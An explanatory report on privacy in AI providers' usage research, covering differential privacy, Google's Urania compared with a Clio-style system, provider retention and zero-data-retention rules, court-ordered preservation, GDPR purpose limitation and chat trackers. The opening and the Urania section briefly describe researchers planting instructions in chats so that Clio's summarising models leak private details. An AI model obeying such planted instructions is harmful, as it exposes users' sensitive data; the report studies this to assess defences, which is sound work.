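Clio's safeguards depend on language models following instructions, such as leaving out names, and Annamalai and colleagues bypassed them by planting their own instructions. Differential privacy relies on mathematics instead. The publisher adds enough random noise to a statistic to limit how much any one person's data can change the result. OpenAI, Google and Apple use this method for some of their usage statistics. The noise can protect Dana from people who read those statistics, but it barely changes conclusions about large groups, which may be the ones a provider values most.

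### The definition

Suppose a provider wants to publish the number of users whose agents called a telephone connector last month. Imagine two versions of its records that are identical, except that one includes Dana's data and the other doesn't. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls a randomised procedure K ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set of possible results S:

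Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing Dana's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Smaller values of epsilon (ε) give a stricter guarantee. At ε = 0, the result can't depend on the data at all, which makes it useless. Dana's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most 148 times as likely at ε = 5.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana's record is in the data. A result published at ε = 1 could raise that to at most 73%, and one published at ε = 5 to at most 99.3%. These limits hold whatever else the reader knows, even if they have every other record. Blurring locations and deleting names give no such guarantee, because how well they work depends on what outside information an attacker has.

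Many systems use a looser version with a second number, delta (δ), which is roughly a small probability that the limit fails.

### Noise on a small count and a large one

The simplest way to meet the definition is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large errors rare. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity (the most that one person can change the result) divided by ε. If each user counts only once, the sensitivity is 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is also 1. The chance that the error is larger than *t* is then e^(−*t*), so 95% of errors are no larger than 3.

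| True number of users | Published number, 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 100% |
| 100 | 97 to 103 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 9,997 to 10,003 | 0.03% |

A reader who sees a 3 can't tell whether the true number is 2, 3 or 4, so no single user is exposed. The three users as a group have less protection. A published 3 is about 20 (e³) times as likely when the true count is 3 as when it is 0, so the reader can be fairly sure that somebody used the connector. In general, the guarantee for a group of *k* people weakens to *k* × ε.

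The table also assumes that each user contributes only once. If the provider counted sessions instead and Dana could have up to 20, the sensitivity would be 20 and the published number could easily be off by 60. To keep the noise small, the provider has to cap the number of sessions it counts per user. *Clio*-style systems make this harder, since a user with several conversations can affect both the clusters and the statistics about each cluster. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) concludes that a guarantee for each user requires both a cap and a running total of the privacy loss from every stage.

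Noise also stops an attack that minimum group sizes don't. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes someone who asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named Mr X have it. Both groups are large, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether Mr X has the trait. If each answer had Laplace noise at ε = 1, the difference would typically be off by about 2, enough to hide whether he has it.

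However, every answer uses up some privacy. Two answers at ε = 1 give a combined guarantee of ε = 2. If the provider answered the same question 400 times with fresh noise each time, a reader could average the answers and recover the true count almost exactly. Dwork and Roth state that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, whichever method is used. A provider that updates its statistics every month therefore has to decide how much privacy its users may lose over a year, as well as in each release.

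### Whom the guarantee protects

A differential privacy guarantee applies to a particular unit, which may be a message, a session, a user or an organisation. Suppose 2,000 users of a coding agent used a telephone connector in August. In September, one large company starts building a telephone product, and all 5,000 of its developers begin using the connector. With a guarantee of ε = 1 for each user, the published count rises from 2,000 to 7,000, give or take 3. The noise hides whether any one developer used the connector, but it is too small to hide the increase caused by the company's project. A competitor that knew who was hiring telephone engineers might guess which company it was.

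For the company as a whole, the guarantee would be ε = 5,000, which is no protection. To give each organisation ε = 1, the provider would need noise with a scale of 5,000, and the count could be off by 15,000. It would be better to count organisations instead of users, because one company could then change the result by at most 1 and the small noise in the table would be enough. The provider could no longer publish the number of developers, but a reader who wants to know how widely businesses have adopted the connector may not need it.

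In *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, Clark, Garfinkel and claffy describe another problem with protecting companies. In their example, 100 firms report what share of their computers have the latest security update, and a researcher publishes the average with noise at ε = 1. One firm can change the average by at most 0.01, so the published figure is usually within 0.03 of the truth. If no firm has updated anything, readers will see a figure close to zero and conclude that every firm has done badly. The statistic embarrasses all the firms even though the privacy guarantee holds for each one. Clark and colleagues suggest asking a less revealing question, such as how many firms have updated more than half their computers.

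### Urania, step by step

Adding noise to a count is easy, but it is much harder to add it to a written description such as "Debug time zone and scheduling errors in software". Urania, a research system from Google, gets round this by building its descriptions from counts. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
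2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the centres of the clusters, with enough noise that no single conversation can move them much. Each conversation joins the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the small ones. For the rest, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster and adds noise to those counts too.
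4. Another model writes the description from the most common keywords alone.

The model that writes the description never sees a conversation, so a hidden instruction in a planted chat can't make it copy out someone's medical history. An attacker could at most influence which of the 200 keywords rank highest. The privacy losses from each step add up, including the loss from compiling the keyword list if that also uses private conversations.

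Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code. They ran both systems on a public collection of chats. The total ε in this table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics from the Clio-style system that Urania also found | Comparisons in which a model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
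| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No noise | 91% | – |

Urania found about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting but only 300 at the strongest, where most topics disappeared. The weakest setting allows one conversation to make a result up to 24 million times as likely, so its worst-case guarantee offers little protection.

The preference for Urania's summaries is limited evidence of their quality. The judge was a language model, and when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-style system categorized it as "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice this loss of detail more than the model did.

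Another test measured whether an attacker could tell from the published summaries that a sensitive conversation had been included among 100 artificial ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania (at ε = 21) and 0.58 against the Clio-style system. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) calls this evidence of "significantly stronger protection". But with 200 runs, chance alone could shift each score by about 0.04, so the gap may be accidental.

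CLIOPATRA provides better evidence, because its attacker was trying to extract a disease. Annamalai and colleagues gave Urania a keyword list containing every age, gender and disease in their medical chats, and let it describe clusters of any size. Both choices should have made leaks more likely, yet the attack was far less reliable than it was against Clio's design. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote the Urania paper, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful.

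Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, and Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work. Someone who discussed the same illness in twenty conversations would have a much weaker guarantee than someone who mentioned it once. The guarantee could be weaker still for someone using a coding agent, because one project could fill hundreds of sessions.

### Which providers use it in 2026

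Among the companies that run large chatbots, OpenAI has gone furthest in using differential privacy. In February, OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, a regular series of public statistics about ChatGPT that covers topics, age groups, countries and the share of messages that are for work. According to the documentation for the first version, OpenAI classifies 100,000 consumer messages from each month and adds noise at ε = 2. A single message can affect up to 21 of the published breakdowns, so OpenAI sets the noise according to the message's combined effect on all of them.

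The unit of protection is one message, but sampling also does a great deal to protect a person who sends a thousand messages a month. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, a random sample of 100,000 messages a month would contain roughly one message in 800,000. That person would have about one chance in 800 of appearing in the sample at all.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, whose sessions would reveal the most about a company. OpenAI describes the data in its separate series on business use as "de-identified" and "aggregated", but it also keeps enough detail to produce reports on single customers. An enterprise customer can use OpenAI's *Request your Enterprise Signals benchmark* to ask for a comparison of its own AI use with that of typical and leading firms.

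Google has the strictest deployed system, though it covers a narrower product. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google studies what people record with the Recorder app on Pixel phones. If the user has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them to sealed hardware that Google's staff can't look into. A small model there sorts the transcripts into topics, and Google receives only the topic totals, with noise added to guarantee ε = 1 for each user. Developers can change the question they ask the model without weakening the guarantee, and the noise would hide the answer even if the question were designed to single out one user.

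In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) announced that Google had since extended this approach to SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. This version will use data about how well the service's tools work, while the content itself stays on the phone. Like Recorder, SafetyCore has little in common with an agent such as Dana's, whose requests Google would have to process on its servers.

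Apple adds the noise on the phone, before any data reaches the company. To find popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji, Apple queries phones whose owners share analytics to learn whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. Each phone sometimes sends the true answer and sometimes a random one, so Apple can't trust any single reply. Hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. According to Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, an older description of its methods, the company applies ε to each contribution and limits how many a user can make.

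Adding noise on the phone protects users better from the company but makes the results much less accurate. If Apple asked a million phones a yes-or-no question, using the simplest method of this kind at ε = 1, its estimate of how many had seen the term could easily be off by 1,900, compared with 3 if Apple collected the true answers and added the noise itself. Apple could still detect a count of 10,000 but would probably miss a count of several hundred.

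Anthropic doesn't use a formal guarantee for its usage research. When it introduced Clio in 2024, it said such guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written descriptions, and the topics lost in Urania lend this some support. Anthropic's 2026 checks rely on minimum sizes, human review and the EDPB's tests. Some users of ChatGPT, Pixel phones and iPhones have a mathematical guarantee, but none of these systems provides one for sessions in Codex or Claude Code.

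### The smoker

A provider that gave every user and company a strict differential privacy guarantee could still harm them with what it learned. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurer raises her premiums after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study harms her, but her premiums would have risen even if she had refused to take part. The study may also help her by persuading her to quit smoking.

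Differential privacy doesn't count this as a loss of privacy, because the harm comes from a fact about smokers and not from Mary's record. It limits only the extra harm that someone suffers by taking part in the study. Dwork chose this definition because a method that prevented readers from learning anything new about smokers would also prevent the study from finding that smoking is dangerous.

The same thing could happen to Dana's employer. A provider might analyse how thousands of companies reacted to its last price rise and find that small firms selling software to clinics rarely switch to a rival. It could then offer these firms smaller discounts the next time it renews their contracts. Dana's employer would pay more, even if it had opted out of all research or become a customer after the study ended.

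To do this, the provider needs to know a general rule and that the rule applies to Dana's employer. Differential privacy protects the records used to find the rule, but it doesn't hide the second fact, which the provider can get from the company's name on the invoice.

### When other people's data is enough

Some scholars argue that Dwork's definition leaves out part of what privacy should cover. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues in *Predictive Privacy* (2021) that a company can violate someone's privacy by using data about many other people to predict sensitive information about them, without their knowledge or against their will. By that standard, an insurer that used the study to guess the health of a smoker who had told it nothing would violate the smoker's privacy, however well the study protected its participants.

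The main objection to Mühlhoff's idea is that it covers too much. Doctors also use other patients' records to predict who is likely to fall ill, and few people would want them to stop. The harm may come from what a company does with a prediction, in which case rules against discrimination or unfair pricing would address it more directly. Mühlhoff partly answers this by focusing on predictions that could lead to unequal treatment. His idea fits a provider that infers from Dana's sessions that she is a novice and offers her worse terms. It fits less well if the provider only learns that demand for telephone software is rising, since it has predicted nothing about any particular person.

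In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations among people who share some characteristic. Most data law deals with the vertical relation, for example through rules about Dana's consent. But if Dana agrees to let a provider study her sessions, the results may affect developers at other dental software companies who never agreed to anything. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should help decide which uses of data are legitimate, because individual consent can't represent everyone affected.

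This would be hard to do for a provider with users in dozens of countries, and it isn't obvious which public should decide. Defenders of individual control have a deeper worry, that a majority could approve using people's data in ways some of them strongly oppose. Viljoen accepts that a good enough public purpose can sometimes justify collecting data without each person's consent. A labour ministry studying which jobs agents were replacing might have such a purpose, but so might a government trying to find out which companies were working on a sensitive technology.

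*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models the same problem in a market where a platform buys data from users whose characteristics are correlated. The less a user's data would add to what the platform already knows from other users' data, the less the platform has to pay for it.

In a small version of the model, Dana and a colleague each have a characteristic that the platform wants to estimate. The two characteristics have a correlation of 0.9, and each person can share a signal that is half information and half noise. The table shows how much of the platform's uncertainty about Dana the signals remove.

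| Who shares data | Reduction in uncertainty about Dana |
|---|---|
| Only Dana | 50% |
| Only her colleague | 41% |
| Both | 63% |

If Dana's colleague shares, the platform learns 41% without Dana's help. Her own data adds only 22 percentage points, so the platform can offer to pay her for only those 22 points. She may well accept, because refusing would protect very little, but she will then have lost 63% of her privacy in total. The same reasoning applies to her colleague. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people share too much data at too low a price. They also identify conditions in which shutting down the data market would raise overall welfare, even though the platform would lose its profit from the data.

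This result assumes that people lose something when a platform learns about them. If a provider uses the data to fix common failures in its agent, Dana gains from her colleague's sharing, and people could share too little instead of too much. Providers also rarely pay money for usage data, though a free or discounted service can work like a payment. The model is most convincing for information that a provider could use against its customers, such as how likely they are to accept a higher price.

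### Does any of this restrain the provider?

These ideas support a more general criticism of the privacy methods that AI companies advertise. It goes as follows:

1. A provider's advantage from usage data comes mainly from population-level inference, such as learning which products are spreading and which customers will pay more.
2. Differential privacy and similar methods aim to preserve exactly this kind of inference.
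3. The provider still holds the raw records, so it can also study single customers whenever it chooses.
4. These methods therefore leave the provider's power intact.

How much population-level inference matters depends on what the provider wants to do. Setting prices or deciding which industry to enter next requires reliable facts about thousands of customers, and noise equivalent to a few users makes no difference. But a provider that wants to launch a product before a particular customer does needs to know what that customer is building. A strict guarantee for each organisation would prevent anyone who saw only the published or internal statistics from learning this.

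Differential privacy is designed to preserve facts about large groups, and Anthropic's threat model doesn't count population-level inference as a harm. But Urania's results show that the methods can lose a lot of information when the groups are small. A product manager who received only Urania's strictest output would have missed 92% of the topics in the Clio-style version, quite possibly including new and specialised uses that nobody else had noticed. Noise therefore restricts a provider looking for a niche more than one studying the whole market.

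Whether the provider still holds the raw records depends on the system. OpenAI adds noise when it publishes Signals, but it keeps the underlying messages and account records, and it can use company-level data to prepare a customer's benchmark. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania doesn't address the risks of collecting conversations in one place. Google's Recorder system and Apple's Genmoji system do address them, since neither company can read the individual records it analyses. The argument therefore fails at this step for those two products, but it holds for most agent sessions, which the provider has to process in readable form and often stores.

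Defenders of these methods can accept much of this and still point to several benefits. If a company's analysts can see only noisy totals, they can't look up Dana out of curiosity or pick out her employer before a contract negotiation. This protection depends on access rules that the company sets and can change. The noise also protects the three users of a rare connector from being singled out by a journalist, competitor or court that obtains only the statistics.

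Differential privacy also lets a company safely publish more. Economists and competitors can then use some facts that only the provider had before, which reduces its advantage. OpenAI presents differential privacy as one of several protections that make Signals possible, along with minimum group sizes and the removal of personal details. But companies can publish without it, as Anthropic's reports show, and OpenAI can still analyse the same messages without the noise for its own planning. Limiting this internal use would require rules about how long a provider may keep the records and what it may use them for.

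## How long usage data is kept and what it may be used for

AI providers set most of the rules for keeping and using usage data in their privacy policies and contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI normally erase a deleted chat within 30 days, and most API requests within 30 days of receiving them. Providers can keep safety labels, de-identified copies and statistics much longer, and a court can order them to stop deleting data. European law restricts what a provider may do with personal data but doesn't cover anonymous statistics. In 2026, researchers found that many chatbots pass chat titles, and sometimes whole prompts, to advertising and analytics companies.

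### Retention periods

The table shows the main rules at the two companies in late 2026. They come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers) and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (for businesses), and from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and developer documentation.

| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
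| Chats in business products | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | For as long as the customer's settings allow, then up to 30 days |
| API requests and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; longer for functions that store conversations |
| Content flagged as a violation | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if the law or safety requires it |
| Safety labels | Up to 7 years for flagged sessions | In the same abuse logs, normally up to 30 days |

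Anthropic can keep a flagged session's safety scores for five years longer than the session itself. If a classifier mistook Dana's test commands for an attack on the clinics' email system, Anthropic could delete her code after two years but keep the mistaken score, and nobody could then check it against the original session.

Neither company's rules set a fixed retention period for ordinary metadata, such as usage statistics and billing records. Anthropic promises to keep consumers' personal data only "as long as reasonably necessary" for the purposes in its privacy policy.

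Anthropic can keep a business customer's coding sessions for much longer than the 30 days that apply to API traffic. Its Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of its employees' activity. Claude Code and Cowork transcripts available through that API are kept for six years unless the organisation sets another period. Dana's employer might want such an archive, but it would also leave Anthropic with years of the company's source code and error messages.

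In 2025, Google deleted consumer chats with Gemini after 18 months by default, and Microsoft did the same with Copilot. Google kept chats for up to three years if its human reviewers had read them, and separated those chats from the user's account.

### What deletion and opting in to training change

When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic stops using it to train future models. Deletion doesn't affect models Anthropic has already trained or training runs under way. It doesn't change published statistics either, so if Dana's session was one of the 600 in a cluster about scheduling errors, the cluster's description and count would stay the same.

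Consumers who let Anthropic train on their data also accept a longer retention period. Anthropic introduced this choice in August 2025 and gave existing users until 8 October to decide (Anthropic, 2025). If a user agrees, Anthropic may keep their de-identified chats and coding sessions in its training systems for up to five years. The rule covers new sessions and old ones that the user resumes.

Business data, by contrast, is not used for training by default. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic also requires express permission. API customers can share their data through Anthropic's Development Partner Program and leave at any time, but Anthropic may keep data already shared for up to two years.

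### What zero data retention covers

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't store a business customer's prompts or responses "at rest" after it returns the answer if the customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) contract. The servers still have to process the text, and automated safety checks can run on it.

A customer needs the provider's approval for zero data retention (ZDR), and the contract doesn't cover consumer accounts. Anthropic also enables ZDR separately for each organisation. If Dana signed in to Claude Code with her personal account, her employer's contract wouldn't cover the session, even though she was working on the employer's code.

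Several kinds of data can remain under ZDR:

- **Usage data.** Anthropic may keep statistics about Claude Code if the customer has metrics logging turned on. OpenAI's "system data", such as billing records, also falls outside ZDR.
- **Output templates.** Anthropic caches the template for a structured answer for up to 24 hours after its last use. Field names such as "missed_appointments" therefore outlast the request.
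- **Flagged sessions.** Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a session that its safety systems flag for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them.
- **Data that the law requires the provider to keep.**

The rules are less clear for labels that a model derives from the text. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI promises to exclude customer content from its abuse logs, but it counts classifier outputs as metadata. This wording would allow OpenAI to delete a prompt but keep a label for it.

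ZDR would therefore only partly limit what the analyst could learn in the invented example, where the analyst inferred that Dana's employer was building an automated receptionist. Without stored sessions, the analyst couldn't read the source code or work out how much time the developers spent on new code. But the provider would still need to count requests for billing, so it would probably know that a new access key was sending tens of thousands of them, a sign that the product was growing.

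### Agents that need stored state

Whether an agent can work under ZDR depends largely on where its memory is stored. Dana's coding agent keeps the conversation on her laptop and sends it again with each request, so the provider doesn't have to store anything. According to Anthropic, tools that run commands, edit files or save notes on the customer's machines are compatible with ZDR.

Suppose the automated receptionist instead calls a patient, leaves a message and resumes the task when the patient rings back the next day. If the company builds it on Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent's sessions, Anthropic has to store the transcript overnight. The table shows how long the providers keep data from such functions, even under a ZDR contract.

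| What the agent uses | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A session that the provider stores and resumes | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it |
| A batch of requests to run later | 29 days | Until the customer deletes it |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Code that runs on the provider's servers | Up to 30 days | Until the temporary workspace expires or the customer deletes it |

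A developer with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could use an API function without noticing that the agreement doesn't cover it, because Anthropic's API accepts the request and applies the function's own retention period. In Claude Code on an enterprise plan with ZDR, Anthropic instead turns off features that would need to store prompts or answers.

Dana's employer could avoid the problem by storing the receptionist's history in its own database and sending it with each request, but that would take more engineering, and the company would have to secure the transcripts itself. ZDR is therefore practical for a complex agent mainly when the customer can build and run the agent's memory.

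### Exceptions for the most capable models

In 2026, Anthropic decided that its strongest models were too risky to offer without any stored record. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it introduced a 30-day retention period from 9 June for models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). On Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the data stays with the cloud provider.

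Anthropic argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and each message in an espionage campaign may look harmless on its own. To limit the loss of privacy, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read the retained data, for example after a safety system flags it, and records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

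The argument is sound, but it also applies to commercial inference. Someone who can compare thousands of requests can see a customer's product plan more clearly. A customer that accepts retention for safety has to rely on Anthropic's access rules to prevent other uses.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different solution, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions while the customer keeps control of the stored data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive only a "narrowly defined safety signal". That signal is still an inference about the customer, though a very limited one if the system works as OpenAI describes.

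Anthropic soon softened its rule. It announced that companies with ZDR would be able to keep the data on their own servers or with approved cloud providers, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5 without retention until that system was ready. In November, its documentation still listed 30-day retention as the default for its newest models, including Fable 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorised an exception. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers after written notice. A company that builds its product on ZDR therefore can't assume the next model will be available on the same terms.

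### When a court overrides the policy

In 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence, including ones users had deleted.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without ZDR. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. Customers with ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve.

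OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. Its obligation to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it still held some conversations from April to September in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. If a user deleted a chat in June 2025, expecting it to disappear within 30 days, OpenAI could still have had a copy in October.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case and wanted to search for relevant ones instead. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access gave users enough protection.

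Those restrictions probably protect users more than de-identification does. Zaman and Garimella found that a model can often infer gender and country from chats even after direct personal statements are removed. The lawyers in the case are allowed to use the conversations only for the lawsuit, which should prevent most such analysis. But users who agreed to OpenAI's privacy policy in 2023 could hardly have foreseen that a newspaper's lawyers would receive their conversations.

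Retention policies normally include an exception for legal obligations, so OpenAI could comply without breaking its policy. Even if a provider promises to delete data after 30 days, a court can order it to keep the data before then.

### Purpose limitation in European law

Retention rules determine only which records a provider still has. In the EU, the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation restricts what the provider may do with them. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

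To decide whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, the provider has to consider how closely the two are related, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is, what consequences the use could have, and what safeguards exist. If Dana's session fails because of a fault in the agent, using the records to fix the fault is closely related to the service she asked for. Using them to estimate her skill and offer her worse terms is not closely related to that service, so the provider would probably need her consent or another legal basis.

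The GDPR presumes that reusing data for statistics is compatible with the original purpose, provided the company applies suitable safeguards. A provider can therefore often count how many sessions concern scheduling errors without asking users again. The presumption doesn't cover using the results for decisions about a particular person.

For business customers, the provider usually acts only as a processor, which handles personal data on the customer's behalf and under its instructions. Anthropic describes itself this way for its API. If a processor uses the data for its own purposes, the GDPR treats it as a controller, and it must justify that use. This helps explain why Anthropic's business policy makes anonymization conditional on the contract: "If permitted in your contract with us, we may anonymize your organization's data".

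Purpose limitation, like the EDPB's tests of anonymity, protects only individuals, so Dana's employer would have to rely on its contract or competition law to protect its plans for the receptionist.

### Why anonymous data can last indefinitely

Once data is anonymous by standards such as the EDPB's three tests, the GDPR and its purpose limitation rule no longer apply. The provider can use the data for pricing or product planning and keep it forever, and Dana has no right to have it deleted.

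Both companies' policies allow them to keep de-identified data longer than the original. Anthropic may "anonymize or de-identify" consumers' personal data for research or statistics, "in which case we may retain this information for longer". OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise doesn't cover chats the company has "already de-identified and disassociated from your account". In ConductAtlas's archived copy of OpenAI's privacy policy, this exception applies only with the user's permission.

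These clauses treat anonymising and de-identifying data as nearly the same, but under the GDPR the difference can determine whether a provider needs a justification for keeping the data. Removing the name and account number from Dana's transcript would still leave mentions of two clinic chains, a fault and a file structure that her colleagues would recognise. The transcript would probably remain personal data, and the provider would still need a justification for keeping it. By contrast, a count of 600 sessions about scheduling errors is very likely anonymous.

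There is a good case for exempting real statistics from time limits, because they pose little risk to any one person and economists need many years of figures to separate trends from seasonal patterns. But the exemption means that a 30-day limit hardly restricts population-level inference. A provider can count how many of each month's sessions called a telephone connector before it deletes them. After ten years it would have 120 monthly figures and a detailed history of the market.

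A short retention limit still protects users, mainly by preventing analyses the provider didn't think of before it deleted the data. If the provider decides in 2028 to study which industries adopted telephone agents first, it can't go back to sessions it deleted in 2026. It can use only the labels and counts it saved.

### Advertising

Advertising gives providers a new reason to study individual users. Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT show adverts. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI worked with the advertising company Criteo on a trial for free users in the United States in early 2026. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to target adverts.

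OpenAI promises consumers, "We do not share your chat content for marketing or advertising purposes." This restricts what OpenAI gives to others, but not necessarily how it uses that content itself. A provider can match an advert to a chat's topic without showing the advertiser any of the text.

OpenAI may also be able to add information from outside ChatGPT. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) describes an investigation of "__obi", a cookie (a small file that a website saves in the browser). The cookie can accompany data about a person's activity on advertisers' websites and seems designed to connect that activity to a ChatGPT account. The investigators didn't observe the match itself, which would happen on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI makes that match, it could learn, for example, that someone who asked about back pain later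 bought a mattress.

### Chat titles and prompts that reach outside trackers

A tracker is code from another company that a website includes to measure its visitors or how well its adverts work. A chatbot that shows no adverts may still use trackers, for instance to learn which of its adverts on other sites bring in customers.

Several teams tested chatbots for trackers in 2026. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) sent one prompt, "pregnancy test near me", to 20 popular chatbots and searched the resulting network traffic. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 platforms in May 2026, including 17 specialised for education, health and legal advice. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish institute, examined four services for a report called LeakyLM and then nine for the paper by Oliveira and colleagues.

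| Study | Test | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 chatbots, one prompt | 17 shared data with an outside company; 15 shared a chat's web address or identifier; 3 sent readable conversation text |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 platforms, from the US, with cookies accepted | 21 sent chat titles to trackers; 9 sent exact prompts |
| LeakyLM | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity | All four included outside trackers; Grok exposed the most |
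| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 services, on the web and Android | 6 of 9 websites and 3 of 8 apps disclosed chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots |

Much of this seems to be a side effect of ordinary web design. On a news site, a tracker reads the page title to record which article someone opened. A chatbot writes a title for each conversation, such as "Medication for anxiety", and uses it as the page title, so the same tracker receives a summary of what the person asked. All nine platforms that Bekos and colleagues tested in detail leaked the title when the user returned to an earlier chat.

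Other trackers can collect more. Microsoft Clarity records what appears on a page so the site's owner can replay a visit. Jazlan and colleagues found that Clarity received the pregnancy prompt and parts of the answer from Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn. You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, where any tracker that recorded the address could read it.

Many trackers could also connect a chat to a person. Bekos and colleagues found that on 15 of the 21 platforms that leaked titles, one company received both conversation data and the user's email address, which was sometimes scrambled. In some of these cases, no shared identifier connected the two, so the company would have had to match them another way, such as by internet address.

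Refusing cookies only partly limited what chatbots shared with outside companies. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 80.8% of the outside services in a study of nine chatbots stayed active after a refusal. LeakyLM found that ChatGPT sent chat titles and addresses to Google Analytics for logged-in free users, regardless of their cookie choice. Claude sent the address of the current chat to Intercom, a customer-support company, about every two minutes, but it stopped sending data to Meta when users refused cookies.

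A chat's web address can reveal as much as its text if anyone with the link can open the chat. This was true of guest chats on Grok, while Claude and ChatGPT normally restricted chats to their owners. LeakyLM found no evidence that trackers had opened conversations, only that they could have opened some of them.

The studies disagree about private modes. Jazlan and colleagues found that no private chat exposed its content or the user's identity to an outside company. LeakyLM reports that private mode made no difference. Jazlan and colleagues could have missed later leaks because they sent one prompt and stopped recording when the chatbot finished its answer, but they describe their private-mode test in more detail than LeakyLM describes its own.

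These findings don't apply directly to Dana's session. Her agent runs in a terminal, which has no page title for a web tracker to read, and Bekos and colleagues excluded coding assistants. But they found leaks of chat titles and email addresses from Manus, an agent that people use through a website. A title such as "Prepare layoffs at the Leeds office" could be very revealing.

The trackers also let a few companies see usage across competing services. In the study by Bekos and colleagues, more than 40% of the tracker traffic from 25 general chatbots went to Google, which runs its own chatbot. Google received the titles of some ChatGPT conversations, information that a competitor such as Anthropic can't normally see. Google's contracts with website owners may restrict what it does with this data, and the study found no evidence that Google used it to compete.

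### Replies from providers and regulators

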